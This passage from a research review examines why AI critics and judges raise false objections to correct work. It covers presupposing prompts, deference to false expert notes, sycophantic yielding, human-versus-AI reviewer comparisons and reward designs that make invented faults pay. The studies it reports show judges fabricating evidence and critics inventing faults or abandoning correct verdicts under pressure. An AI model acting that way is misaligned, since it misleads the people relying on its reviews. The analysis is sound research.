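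In this small test, critics did not need to be good at solving standard mechanics problems to avoid false alarms on correct solutions. Haiku 4.5 solved only 13 of 52 such problems and gpt-oss-120b only 11, yet neither faulted a correct solution.

### Questions that presuppose a fault

The question "What is wrong with this proof?" presupposes that the proof has a fault. If the proof is sound, the critic has to either reject the question or make up a fault. "Is anything wrong with this proof?" avoids this problem because "no" is a complete answer.

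Research prompts also use such wording. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) told models that each function "contains a bug" and asked them to find it, partly to stop them from simply answering that there were no errors. The instruction makes sense only when every function has a bug.

Models sometimes fail to correct a false presupposition. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested different ways of introducing a falsehood to Minerva-7B, a small language model. The falsehood persisted when the prompt presupposed it and asked about something else, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France", but not when the prompt stated it openly and then asked for the truth. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that routine requests also suppress corrections, and its test items include a request to explain why GPT-4's parameter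 count reached 10 trillion. Both studies concern facts about the world and neither tested critics, but by analogy, "fix the bug in this function" might be more misleading than "someone says this function has a bug; is that true?"

Experiments on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer, come closer. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that earlier studies had biased models towards changing their answers by telling them to "find problems". It compared such prompts with ones that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The biased prompts made models change their answers more often, which introduced more wrong answers, but accuracy fell only for some models and tests.

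In a more controlled comparison, Zhang (2026, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*) had eleven open-weight models reconsider the same initial answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages, under five different instructions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers caused more new mistakes than new corrections. This is fairly good evidence that wording affects whether a model abandons correct work, but weaker evidence about presupposition, because urging a model to switch is different from assuming there is a fault, and Zhang counted changed answers rather than invented faults.

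None of these experiments asked the same critic both "What is wrong with this?" and "Is anything wrong with this?" about matched correct and faulty work, so the effect of presupposing an error, by itself, is still unmeasured.

A prompt can also contain conflicting cues. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs its critic to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, and to write "No errors found" if the answer is sound. That gives the critic an easy way to approve the work. But the prompt begins by describing the critic as "strict, skeptical, and meticulous", which may make it more likely to object.

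### The opinion of an earlier reviewer

A critic may also receive someone else's verdict along with the work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied this with four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges decided whether another AI agent had completed a task, and automatic checks established the right answer. After each judge gave its verdict, the researchers asked it to judge the same work again, with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

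In the worst combination of judge and dataset, the false note overturned 40% of the judge's correct verdicts. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved successfully but still failed the work in deference to the expert. On four of the five datasets, false notes persuaded judges to reject good work more easily than to accept bad work. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repairs. Brown and colleagues suspect that the passing tests in the agents' records made those repairs harder to reject.

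Even a note from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

In a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers compared notes asserting that a type of error was present with notes asking the judge to check for it. The assertions had a much larger effect, and more confident wording increased it. Naming an expert without saying what the expert believed had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. These results fit the idea that taking a fault for granted does more harm than asking about one. But the judge was reviewing work that really had failed, and the researchers counted the additional types of error it reported without establishing which were false, so the experiment measures suggestibility on flawed work rather than false alarms.

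A one-line instruction told Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. With this instruction, false notes overturned 5% of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 18%. However, notes also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction with the false notes in mind, so it may work less well against other kinds of suggestion.

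### Giving in to a challenge

In many recent experiments, a model answers a question correctly and a user then objects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses the term "unsupported yielding" for cases where the model drops its correct answer without receiving new information. It distinguishes this from "rational updating", in which a model corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

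Yielding and inventing an objection can both end with the rejection of sound work. But a model that yields only has to accept someone else's doubt, without claiming that any particular step is wrong, whereas a model that invents an objection makes the false claim itself, perhaps without any pressure. Yielding could even offset invention, since a critic that yields easily might withdraw a made-up fault as soon as the author protests, along with any real faults it had found. A model that rarely yields may therefore still have a high false-alarm rate.

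Outside pressure can lead a judge to invent an objection, however. Brown and colleagues examined how false notes had changed correct verdicts. The two Claude judges had mostly reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In other cases, more often with the smaller judges, the judge made up evidence or a requirement to support its new verdict.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases when challenged. When their first answer was wrong, the same challenges led them to the correct one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for short factual questions, where empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones.

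Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a simple rule. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, k the share of correct answers it abandons and r the share of wrong answers it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − ak,

which is positive only if a is less than r/(r + k). For the small Qwen model, with r = 0.125 and k = 0.418, the threshold is 23%. If it was right more often than that, challenging it would make its answers worse on average.

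Larger models do better, but may still lose accuracy. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the ratio of harmful switches to helpful ones fell as models grew, and that the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the rates are equal, challenges lower the accuracy of any model that was initially right more than 50% of the time. In *Room to Reconsider*, this threshold was 93.2% for Qwen3-4B, above its initial accuracy of 85.9%, so challenges helped it when it had room for a full reply. It still abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

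In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed challenges about 760,000 times across eleven leading models. Some challenges asserted the opposite verdict and others only expressed doubt. A model's rank on one kind barely predicted its rank on the other, so no single number describes how easily a model yields. One model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Pressure also shifted yes-or-no answers towards "no". In a critic, that shift would cause more false alarms if the question is "Is this proof correct?" but more missed faults if it is "Does this proof contain an error?"

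*Who Flips?* (2026) describes a way to study how the same model produces false arguments and yields to them. The model first argues for a wrong answer on request. In a fresh session, it answers the question normally, and if it is right, it must respond to its own earlier argument. The procedure excludes cases in which the model refuses to write the false argument, so the rate of yielding covers only wrong answers that the model argued for. The refusals would be worth counting too, because they show when a model declines to argue for a wrong answer even when directly instructed to.

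## Human and AI critics compared on the same work

The earlier results for people and AI models come from different tasks, so they can't show which invents more objections. That requires having both criticise the same work. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues did this with human critics and CriticGPT, a critic they had trained from a GPT-4 model, using code written by ChatGPT. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the results now matter mainly as a baseline.

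### Planted bugs and blind ratings

The work consisted of short answers to programming requests, mostly in Python. Contractors edited many of the answers to add subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the models and the researchers to find.

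A second set contained natural bugs, taken from answers that a contractor had earlier rated poorly because of a clear fault. This set favours people because a person had already found every bug in it. The planted bugs instead put the models at a disadvantage.

The human critics came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they declined only 4% of the tasks.

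Other contractors then read four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated on seven-point scales whether each critique had found the known bug, whether it had missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem". They also rated each critique's overall quality. They agreed with each other more about whether a critique had found the known bug than about its other qualities, so the results on false objections are probably noisier than those on bugs found.

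One of the paper's examples shows how hard these ratings can be. CriticGPT objects to the name under which a short encryption program imports its encryption library, and warns that the program throws away a tag that would reveal tampering with the message. According to the caption, at least one of these comments is a hallucinated bug, but it doesn't identify which. The program does throw away the tag, so the invented bug is presumably the one about the name. A rater who didn't know the library would have trouble telling which complaint was invented.

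### More bugs found and more bugs invented

Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human critics did. Contractors preferred the models' critiques of the code with planted bugs to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

But the models also invented far more bugs and made far more nitpicks than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate "quite high". The paper charts these rates but doesn't give exact figures.

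The researchers also tested human-machine teams, in which a contractor started with a review that already contained CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Contractors kept or deleted comments more often than they edited them or wrote new ones. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. Their rate of invented bugs and nitpicks fell between the rates for people alone and CriticGPT alone.

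Starting from an AI review can also make reviewers miss problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment with 29 professional developers. Those who started from an AI-generated review concentrated on the places it flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere in the code. The CriticGPT teams may have avoided this loss because the contractors found so few bugs on their own.

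### Force Sampling Beam Search

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to name the real bug, but also more likely to name one that doesn't exist. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues used Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many critiques of the same code and picks one with the help of a reward model trained on contractors' overall ratings.

Each of CriticGPT's comments begins by quoting a piece of the code, which makes it possible to force the model to comment:

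1. The program writes the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to pick some code and comment on it. The model does this four times, producing four critiques.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending of each and writes the opening marker again. The model now has to add another comment, even if it had finished. It continues each critique in four different ways.
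4. The program repeats the scoring and forcing until there have been four rounds, which produce 28 critiques in all.
5. From all 28, the program chooses the critique with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus per comment can favor longer critiques even when their reward scores are lower. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0, one with four comments scores 0.7, and one with six scores 0.1. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the two-comment critique has the highest total, 1.2. With a bonus of 0.2, the four-comment critique ranks first with 1.5, and with a bonus of 0.4, the six-comment critique ranks first with 2.5.

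The bonus is therefore the drop in reward score that the developer will accept for one more comment. A small bonus keeps out most comments that the reward model scores low, including some about real bugs. A larger one lets in more comments about both real and invented bugs. The researchers tried four settings, at which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four and five comments, and used the four-comment setting for most of their results. They didn't know which setting would be best for training, because they considered it too expensive to collect a separate set of training data for each one.

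The method's first step forces the critic to comment, even when the code is correct. Any fault the critic reports in correct code must be invented, exaggerated or trivial.

### Why people invented fewer bugs

McAleese and colleagues think the human critics missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. They rank lack of specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, second and the difficulty of the tasks third. The shorter reviews might also explain why people invented fewer problems. Raters recorded only whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, so a longer critique had more chances to include one. If one comment in ten were invented, 41% of critiques with five comments would contain an invented bug, compared with 19% of those with two.

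Comparing equal numbers of human and AI comments would show whether people invent fewer bugs only because they write less, or also because their individual comments are more reliable. For each program, a researcher could cut the AI critique down to the number of comments the person made, keeping those the model ranked most important, and then count the false comments on each side. The researcher would also need to count the real bugs found, since a critic can avoid false comments by mentioning only obvious bugs. Making people write more comments would be a worse way to equalise the numbers, because a quota might lead them to invent faults.

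The human-machine teams provide some indirect evidence that the contractors had better judgement than the models. The teams were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT and made fewer false claims, a better combination than the models achieved at any setting of the bonus. Deleting CriticGPT's comments at random would have removed real bugs along with invented ones, so the contractors must have deleted invented bugs more often than real ones, unless the few comments they added made up for the difference. But checking someone else's comment is easier than writing one, so this doesn't show how reliable people's own comments were.

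People may also be more likely than AI reviewers to express a doubt as a question. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 code-review conversations on the software platform GitHub. In comments on human-written code, 88% of those from AI reviewers named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 31% of those from people. People often asked about the author's reasons instead, as in "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" A reviewer who asks this has not claimed that anything is wrong, whereas an AI reviewer that reports the same doubt as a bug has invented an objection if the author had a good reason.

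The CriticGPT comparison cannot give a false-alarm rate for either people or models, because every program in both test sets contained a known bug.

### Answers that people had rated flawless

The closest test on work presumed to be sound used ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues took many answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. CriticGPT wrote one critique of each, this time without the search method, so it was free to report no problem. If it did report one, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

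The gap between 24% and 6% does not measure how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Suppose 6% of all the "flawless" answers were poor, and CriticGPT objected to a quarter of the answers, including all the poor ones. Contractors would then have confirmed a problem in 24% of the answers it objected to, even if they learned nothing new from the critiques. If CriticGPT had instead objected to every answer, the critiques would have to account for the whole increase, either by revealing real problems or by persuading contractors of false ones. The paper does not report how many answers CriticGPT objected to, so the false-alarm rate is unknown here too.

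The other 76% of the objections include some that named a real but minor fault, because contractors confirmed an objection only if the problem substantially lowered the rating. Contractors may also have missed serious faults that the objections correctly named, especially in specialised subjects. The rest were false, but the paper doesn't report how many.

The reward model helped somewhat. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques it had scored highly, contractors found more real problems and fewer invented ones.

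### Reviewers of scientific papers

In a more recent study of peer review, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the rest. The models read the same manuscripts as the reviewers and could also inspect the supplementary files and code. A criticism counted as correct if its main point was true and clearly stated. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

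| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 89.2–95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 80.7–91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 78.2–88.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 76.5–87.1% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 73.0–84.6% |

All three models were significantly less accurate than the top-rated human reviewer, and none was significantly more accurate than the lowest-rated one. The midpoint between the two human figures is 85.7%, so the models were roughly as accurate as a middling human reviewer. The human range is probably a little too wide, because the scientists who judged the criticisms also decided which reviewers were best and worst.

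The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms of each paper and averaged about four, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. Multiplying each error rate by the average number of criticisms gives roughly 0.6 to 0.8 incorrect criticisms per AI review, compared with about 0.8 for the top-rated human and 1.6 for the lowest-rated. By this estimate, AI reviews contained no more incorrect criticisms than human reviews, but they also contained fewer correct ones.

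Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter test for the models, but it could also raise their accuracy, since a model can leave out its weaker points. Their later results show little sign of this for GPT-5.4. When they raised its limit to 15, it made about twice as many criticisms, and the share that were correct, important and well supported rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. An AI model, not a scientist, judged these criticisms.

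About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made. Of these, 81.8% were correct, compared with 84.4% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models' errors therefore did not come mainly from criticisms that human reviewers had not made.

The scientists' written comments describe both invented and exaggerated objections. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction and gives an equation for it. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. A scientist agreed that the information was missing but said that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, normally keep such material internal.

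Complaints like the one about CERN were the most common. Of 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 54 said the reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field, 46 said their criticisms were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 said they had called something missing when it was in the paper. The researchers didn't compile a similar list for human reviewers, so the counts don't show that people exaggerate less.

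The judgements are uncertain. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as the models were wrong. The scientists could probably also tell which criticisms an AI had written, because these had a distinctive format of a claim followed by quotations.

People who used AI reviews at a large conference reported a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. In 2025, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review for AAAI-26, an AI research conference, alongside human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They thought the AI reviews were better than the human ones at finding technical errors (by 0.67 points), but more likely to overemphasise minor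 issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22). The respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and they gave opinions without checking each criticism.

Human reviewers make enough false claims that AI reviewers don't need to be very accurate to match them. In *ReviewScore* (2025), experts checked reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed were incorrect or relied on an incorrect premise. They also found that the reviewed papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions. The 15.2% figure is close to the error rates of the AI reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues, although the papers and criteria were different.

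### Reviewers of code

In code review, the comparison looks worse for AI. The best human figure comes from *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which experts checked comments from ten popular Python projects. Of the comments they could assess, 764 were technically correct and 65 were incorrect, an error rate of 7.8%. These projects may have unusually good reviewers, and the researchers had already filtered out vague comments.

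These studies give no equally careful figure for AI reviewers, but developers' responses provide a rough idea. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and that 43.3% of those rejections were for reporting a problem that did not exist. This means developers considered about 24% of all the reviews false. Some of those judgments may be wrong, since developers can also dismiss real bugs in their own code.

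Data on rejected suggestions are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested but only 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions, 28.7% were incorrect, but the researchers did not take a similar sample of human suggestions. Developers often ignored suggestions for other reasons, such as preferring a different fix, and a reviewer can correctly report a bug while suggesting an incorrect fix.

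Crupi and colleagues compared human reviewers with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, on the same code changes. The model made about 2.4 times as many comments as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the problems they had raised. The researchers checked 292 of its other comments and judged about 40% meaningful. The rest were not necessarily false, since a comment could also fail for being irrelevant to the change. The researchers did not check whether the human reviewers' comments were correct, so the study cannot show whether the model or the humans invented more problems.

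Low overlap with human reviewers is not evidence that AI reviewers invent objections either. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to instruction files for coding agents, and they raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised. These figures measure what the AI reviewers missed, and their other comments could have been true, false or trivial.

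Another AI model would not reliably filter out false comments. Pan and colleagues gave AI judges access to the code and asked them whether individual review comments were technically correct. GLM-5.3, the best general-purpose model they tested, accepted 98.7% of the correct comments but identified only 20.8% of the incorrect ones. A smaller model they trained for the task identified 37.7%. The researchers created most of the incorrect comments by altering correct human ones, so the results may differ for mistakes that AI reviewers make naturally.

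### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap between AI and human critics has probably narrowed in peer review. CriticGPT invented bugs far more often than the people it was compared with, while the three models in the study by Kim and colleagues fell between the best and worst human reviewers. But McAleese and colleagues recorded whether a critique of a short, buggy program contained any invented bug, whereas Kim and colleagues recorded what share of the criticisms of a long scientific paper were wrong. Some of the apparent progress could come from this change of measure, or from the limit of five criticisms.

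Judging by the available figures, AI code reviewers still seem to make false claims roughly three times as often as people (24% against 7.8%). This ratio is very uncertain because the two figures come from different projects and different kinds of judge. CodeRabbit seems to be improving, as the share of its suggestions that were invalid has fallen by 7.5% since its release.

Newer models are not always more reliable critics. Kim and colleagues also built an automated benchmark that measures the share of a model's criticisms that are correct, important and well supported. That share rose from 88.9% for GPT-5.2 to 93.8% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 raised 26.6% of the valid points that human reviewers had made, down from 32.3% for GPT-5.2, so part of its higher accuracy may come from making fewer criticisms.

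## How rewards teach a critic to invent faults or to avoid it

Developers can train a critic with reinforcement learning. The critic writes many critiques, a rule scores each one, and training makes the critic more likely to write the kinds that scored well. How the critic learns to treat correct work depends on the scoring rule.

### When an invented fault pays

Suppose a critic gains b when the judge accepts an objection and loses p when the judge rejects it, while silence pays nothing. If the judge accepts a false objection with probability q, an invented fault earns on average

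qb − (1 − q)p.

Inventing one therefore pays when qb exceeds (1 − q)p.

Suppose a critic earns b = 1 when the judge accepts a false objection, which happens with probability q = 0.2, and loses p when the judge rejects it. Approving sound work earns 0. If p = 0.1, an invented fault earns 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12 on average, so the critic does better by inventing one. If p = 1, an invented fault loses 0.6 on average (0.2 − 0.8), so the critic does better by approving the work. The break-even penalty is p = 0.25.

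A larger penalty can also discourage a critic from reporting real faults, because the judge sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a critic finds a real but subtle error, and the judge has a 40% chance of accepting the objection. With p = 1, reporting the error loses 0.2 on average, so the critic learns not to report it. Any penalty between 0.25 and about 0.67 would deter the invented fault and still reward reporting the real one. This range exists only because the judge is more likely to accept the real fault than the invented one.

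A developer who knows which work is sound can reward the critic without using a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares the two approaches, using a critic that reviewed solutions by a fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when it was rewarded for reaching the correct verdict itself. It improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's decisions were too noisy or too hard to change. Neither approach rewarded false objections, so the result concerns how well a critic learns when its reward depends on a judge, not how often it invents faults.

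### Early critics learned by imitation

The critics that Saunders and colleagues built in 2022 learned to imitate critiques written by people, without any such reward. In the training data, every critique followed a "Yes" to the question of whether the answer had any faults. The researchers supplied that "Yes" whenever they wanted a critique, which forced the model to criticise even a perfect answer.

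One of their published samples shows the effect. Asked for three ways to accompany Bach's motets, the model named them in one sentence. It estimated only an 18% chance that this answer had a flaw. When made to criticise the answer anyway, the model said that it should explain the term "a cappella", could be a complete sentence and "could be clearer in its pronoun use". The answer is already a complete sentence and contains no pronouns. A person marked all three critiques as unhelpful.

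The model also learned to predict whether people would find a critique valid and helpful. It scored the two invented complaints 0.04 and 0.03 out of 1, but gave the nitpick about "a cappella" 0.51. Saunders and colleagues used these scores to choose among critiques, not to train the critic, but they tested whether the scores would make a good training signal. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and tried to pick the honest one from the highest-scoring critique of each. This worked less well than asking the model directly whether each answer had a flaw. They suspect the score favoured nitpicks over severe faults. If so, a critic trained to maximise it might have learned to nitpick.

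People who saw the critiques found fault with 78% of the model's answers, compared with 54% for people working alone. Some of the increase could come from false objections that people accepted. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading answers to judge the reviewers' critiques. The writers considered 71% of critiques valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they did not. But reviewers with help also wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones per answer rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. The check did not cover good answers, since all of these answers had a deliberate flaw. The researchers acknowledge that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one.

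That problem gets worse when the reward comes from people's opinions, as it did when OpenAI trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings. Several later teams used expert scores or known answers instead.

### A correct score with an invented reason

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes such a reward and a flaw in it. Mathematicians scored AI-written proofs of competition problems. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, had to summarise any issues it found and predict the score. As long as its report had the required format, it earned

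1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's.

If a proof is fatally flawed, s is 0, and a verifier that predicts 0 earns 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, even if every issue in its report is imaginary. If the proof is sound, s is 1, and an invented fault halves the reward if it lowers the predicted score to 0.5 and eliminates the reward if it lowers the score to 0.

The reward discourages false alarms, but a verifier that cannot tell whether a proof is sound may still raise them. Suppose its best estimate is a 40% chance that the proof is sound and a 60% chance that it is fatally flawed. Predicting 1 (sound) earns 0.4 on average, predicting 0.5 earns 0.5, and predicting 0 (fatally flawed) earns 0.6. The verifier does best on average by rejecting the proof, and it then has to write something to justify the rejection.

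DeepSeek's remedy, meta-verification, was to have experts rate the verifier's reports and to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. A report gets 0 if all the faults it lists are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if every fault is real or if it lists none, unless it misdescribes something or its score does not match its findings. The verifier's new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows what different reports earn if the meta-verifier applies the rules correctly.

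| Proof | Verifier's report | First reward | With meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (s = 1) | No fault, score 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Invented fault, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minor errors (s = 0.5) | Real fault, score 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| | Invented fault, score 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| | No fault, score 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fatally flawed (s = 0) | Real fault, score 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Real and invented faults, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
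| | Only invented faults, score 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | No fault, score 1 | 0 | 0 |

After training with the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and the training had rewarded the verifier for raising them, so some of the increase could come from reports that the meta-verifier rates too highly. Ratings by the mathematicians would have been better evidence.

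The average also doesn't show how many faults were invented. The share of imperfect reports fell from 30% to 8% if each of them got 0.5, or from 15% to 4% if each got 0. The verifier could also have raised its ratings by naming fewer faults, though approving many flawed proofs would probably have made its scores less accurate. The paper gives no separate results for sound proofs, so it does not show whether false alarms became less common.

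### Labels from repeated checks

As DeepSeek's proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. The team therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses the proof several times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
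3. The system takes the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score. If enough of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no check confirms any fault, the label is 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figures.

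Repeated checks are effective against random mistakes. If each assessment had a 20% chance of confirming a given false fault, independently of the others, a majority of five would confirm it about 6% of the time. But if the fault looks convincing to the model every time, further assessments won't help. This is a particular risk here because DeepSeek trained the same model to verify proofs and to check the verifications. Missed faults are a risk too, since a flawed proof that passes every check gets the label 1, and the verifier then learns to approve proofs like it.

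The same idea can apply when a critic is in use. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a system that must confirm a flaw before it rejects a proof. The system caught the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of eleven valid ones. On the other three, it either reported a flaw or left the question open, which the paper attributes to ambiguous conventions. Three simpler systems invented gaps in valid proofs or complained about standard notation. With only 21 proofs, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

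### Results on valid proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* comes closer to showing how rewards affect false alarms, because it reports a trained verifier's results separately for valid and flawed proofs. The researchers started with the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B and tested it on 94 expert-checked, university-level proofs that were not in the training data. Each row below adds one change to the row above, and d′ and c are calculated from the two percentages.

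| Stage | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 51.6% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Reward for the verdict | 34.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward for the reasons too | 33.9% | 72.1% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| More expert-checked proofs, mostly flawed | 43.2% | 79.8% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| Repaired proofs added | 18.6% | 77.0% | 1.63 | 0.08 |
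| Eight passes required | 20.6% | 85.0% | 1.86 | −0.11 |

Rewarding correct verdicts raised the false-alarm rate by more than ten percentage points. The verifier became slightly better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones, but mostly it just rejected proofs more readily. Rewarding good reasons as well helped it catch more flaws and barely changed the false-alarm rate. This is some evidence that meta-verification won't solve the problem by itself, especially since the meta-verifier in this study could refer to the experts' analysis of each proof.

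The fourth stage added proofs, most of them flawed, that had been hard to judge in earlier checks. The verifier's sensitivity stayed the same, but it rejected more proofs, both correct and flawed. This is the result to expect from the 40/60 example, because an unsure verifier does best by guessing the more common label.

Adding valid proofs to the training data cut the false-alarm rate more than any other change, from 43.2% to 18.6%, with only a small loss in flaws caught. The researchers had AI models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, then kept about 1,200 that strong models judged correct. Some of these proofs may still be wrong, because AI models rather than experts gave the final approval. The test set is also small, and the changes might have had different effects if made in another order. Even so, the results suggest that a critic needs plenty of sound work in its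 training data, whatever the reward.

The final system, shown in the last row, accepts a proof only if the verifier approves it in all eight attempts. If each attempt had an independent 18.6% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, the system would reject about 81% of valid proofs. It rejected 20.6%, so the verifier must have rejected mostly the same ones each time. Requiring several passes therefore rejects far fewer valid proofs than the olympiad example in the first section suggested, but for the same reason a majority vote would remove few of the false alarms.

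### Rewarding a better second answer

A developer can also judge a critique by the revised answer that follows it. An author model answers a question, the critic comments, and the author writes a new answer. If the new answer is correct, the critic earns a reward.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of this reward on grade-school mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The first gave 1 if the new answer was correct, and the second gave the change in correctness from the original answer to the new one. Both made the critic too conservative, so the author model kept correct answers but fixed too few wrong ones. The third gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. This made the critic aggressive, so the author model corrected more mistakes, but the critic did not learn to leave correct answers alone.

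Suppose, as a made-up example, that 80% of first answers are right and the critic cannot tell which. An objection leads the author to fix 30% of wrong answers and spoil 20% of right ones, while silence changes nothing. Objecting to everything therefore fixes 6% of all answers and spoils 16%. If the critic's reward is 1 for every correct final answer, objecting to everything lowers its average reward by 0.10 compared with staying silent. If the reward is still 1 for a fixed answer but only 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, the loss from spoiled answers shrinks to 0.032, and objecting to everything raises the average reward by 0.028. Rewarding the change in correctness gives the critic the same incentive as rewarding the correctness of the final answer, because the critic has no influence over the first answer.

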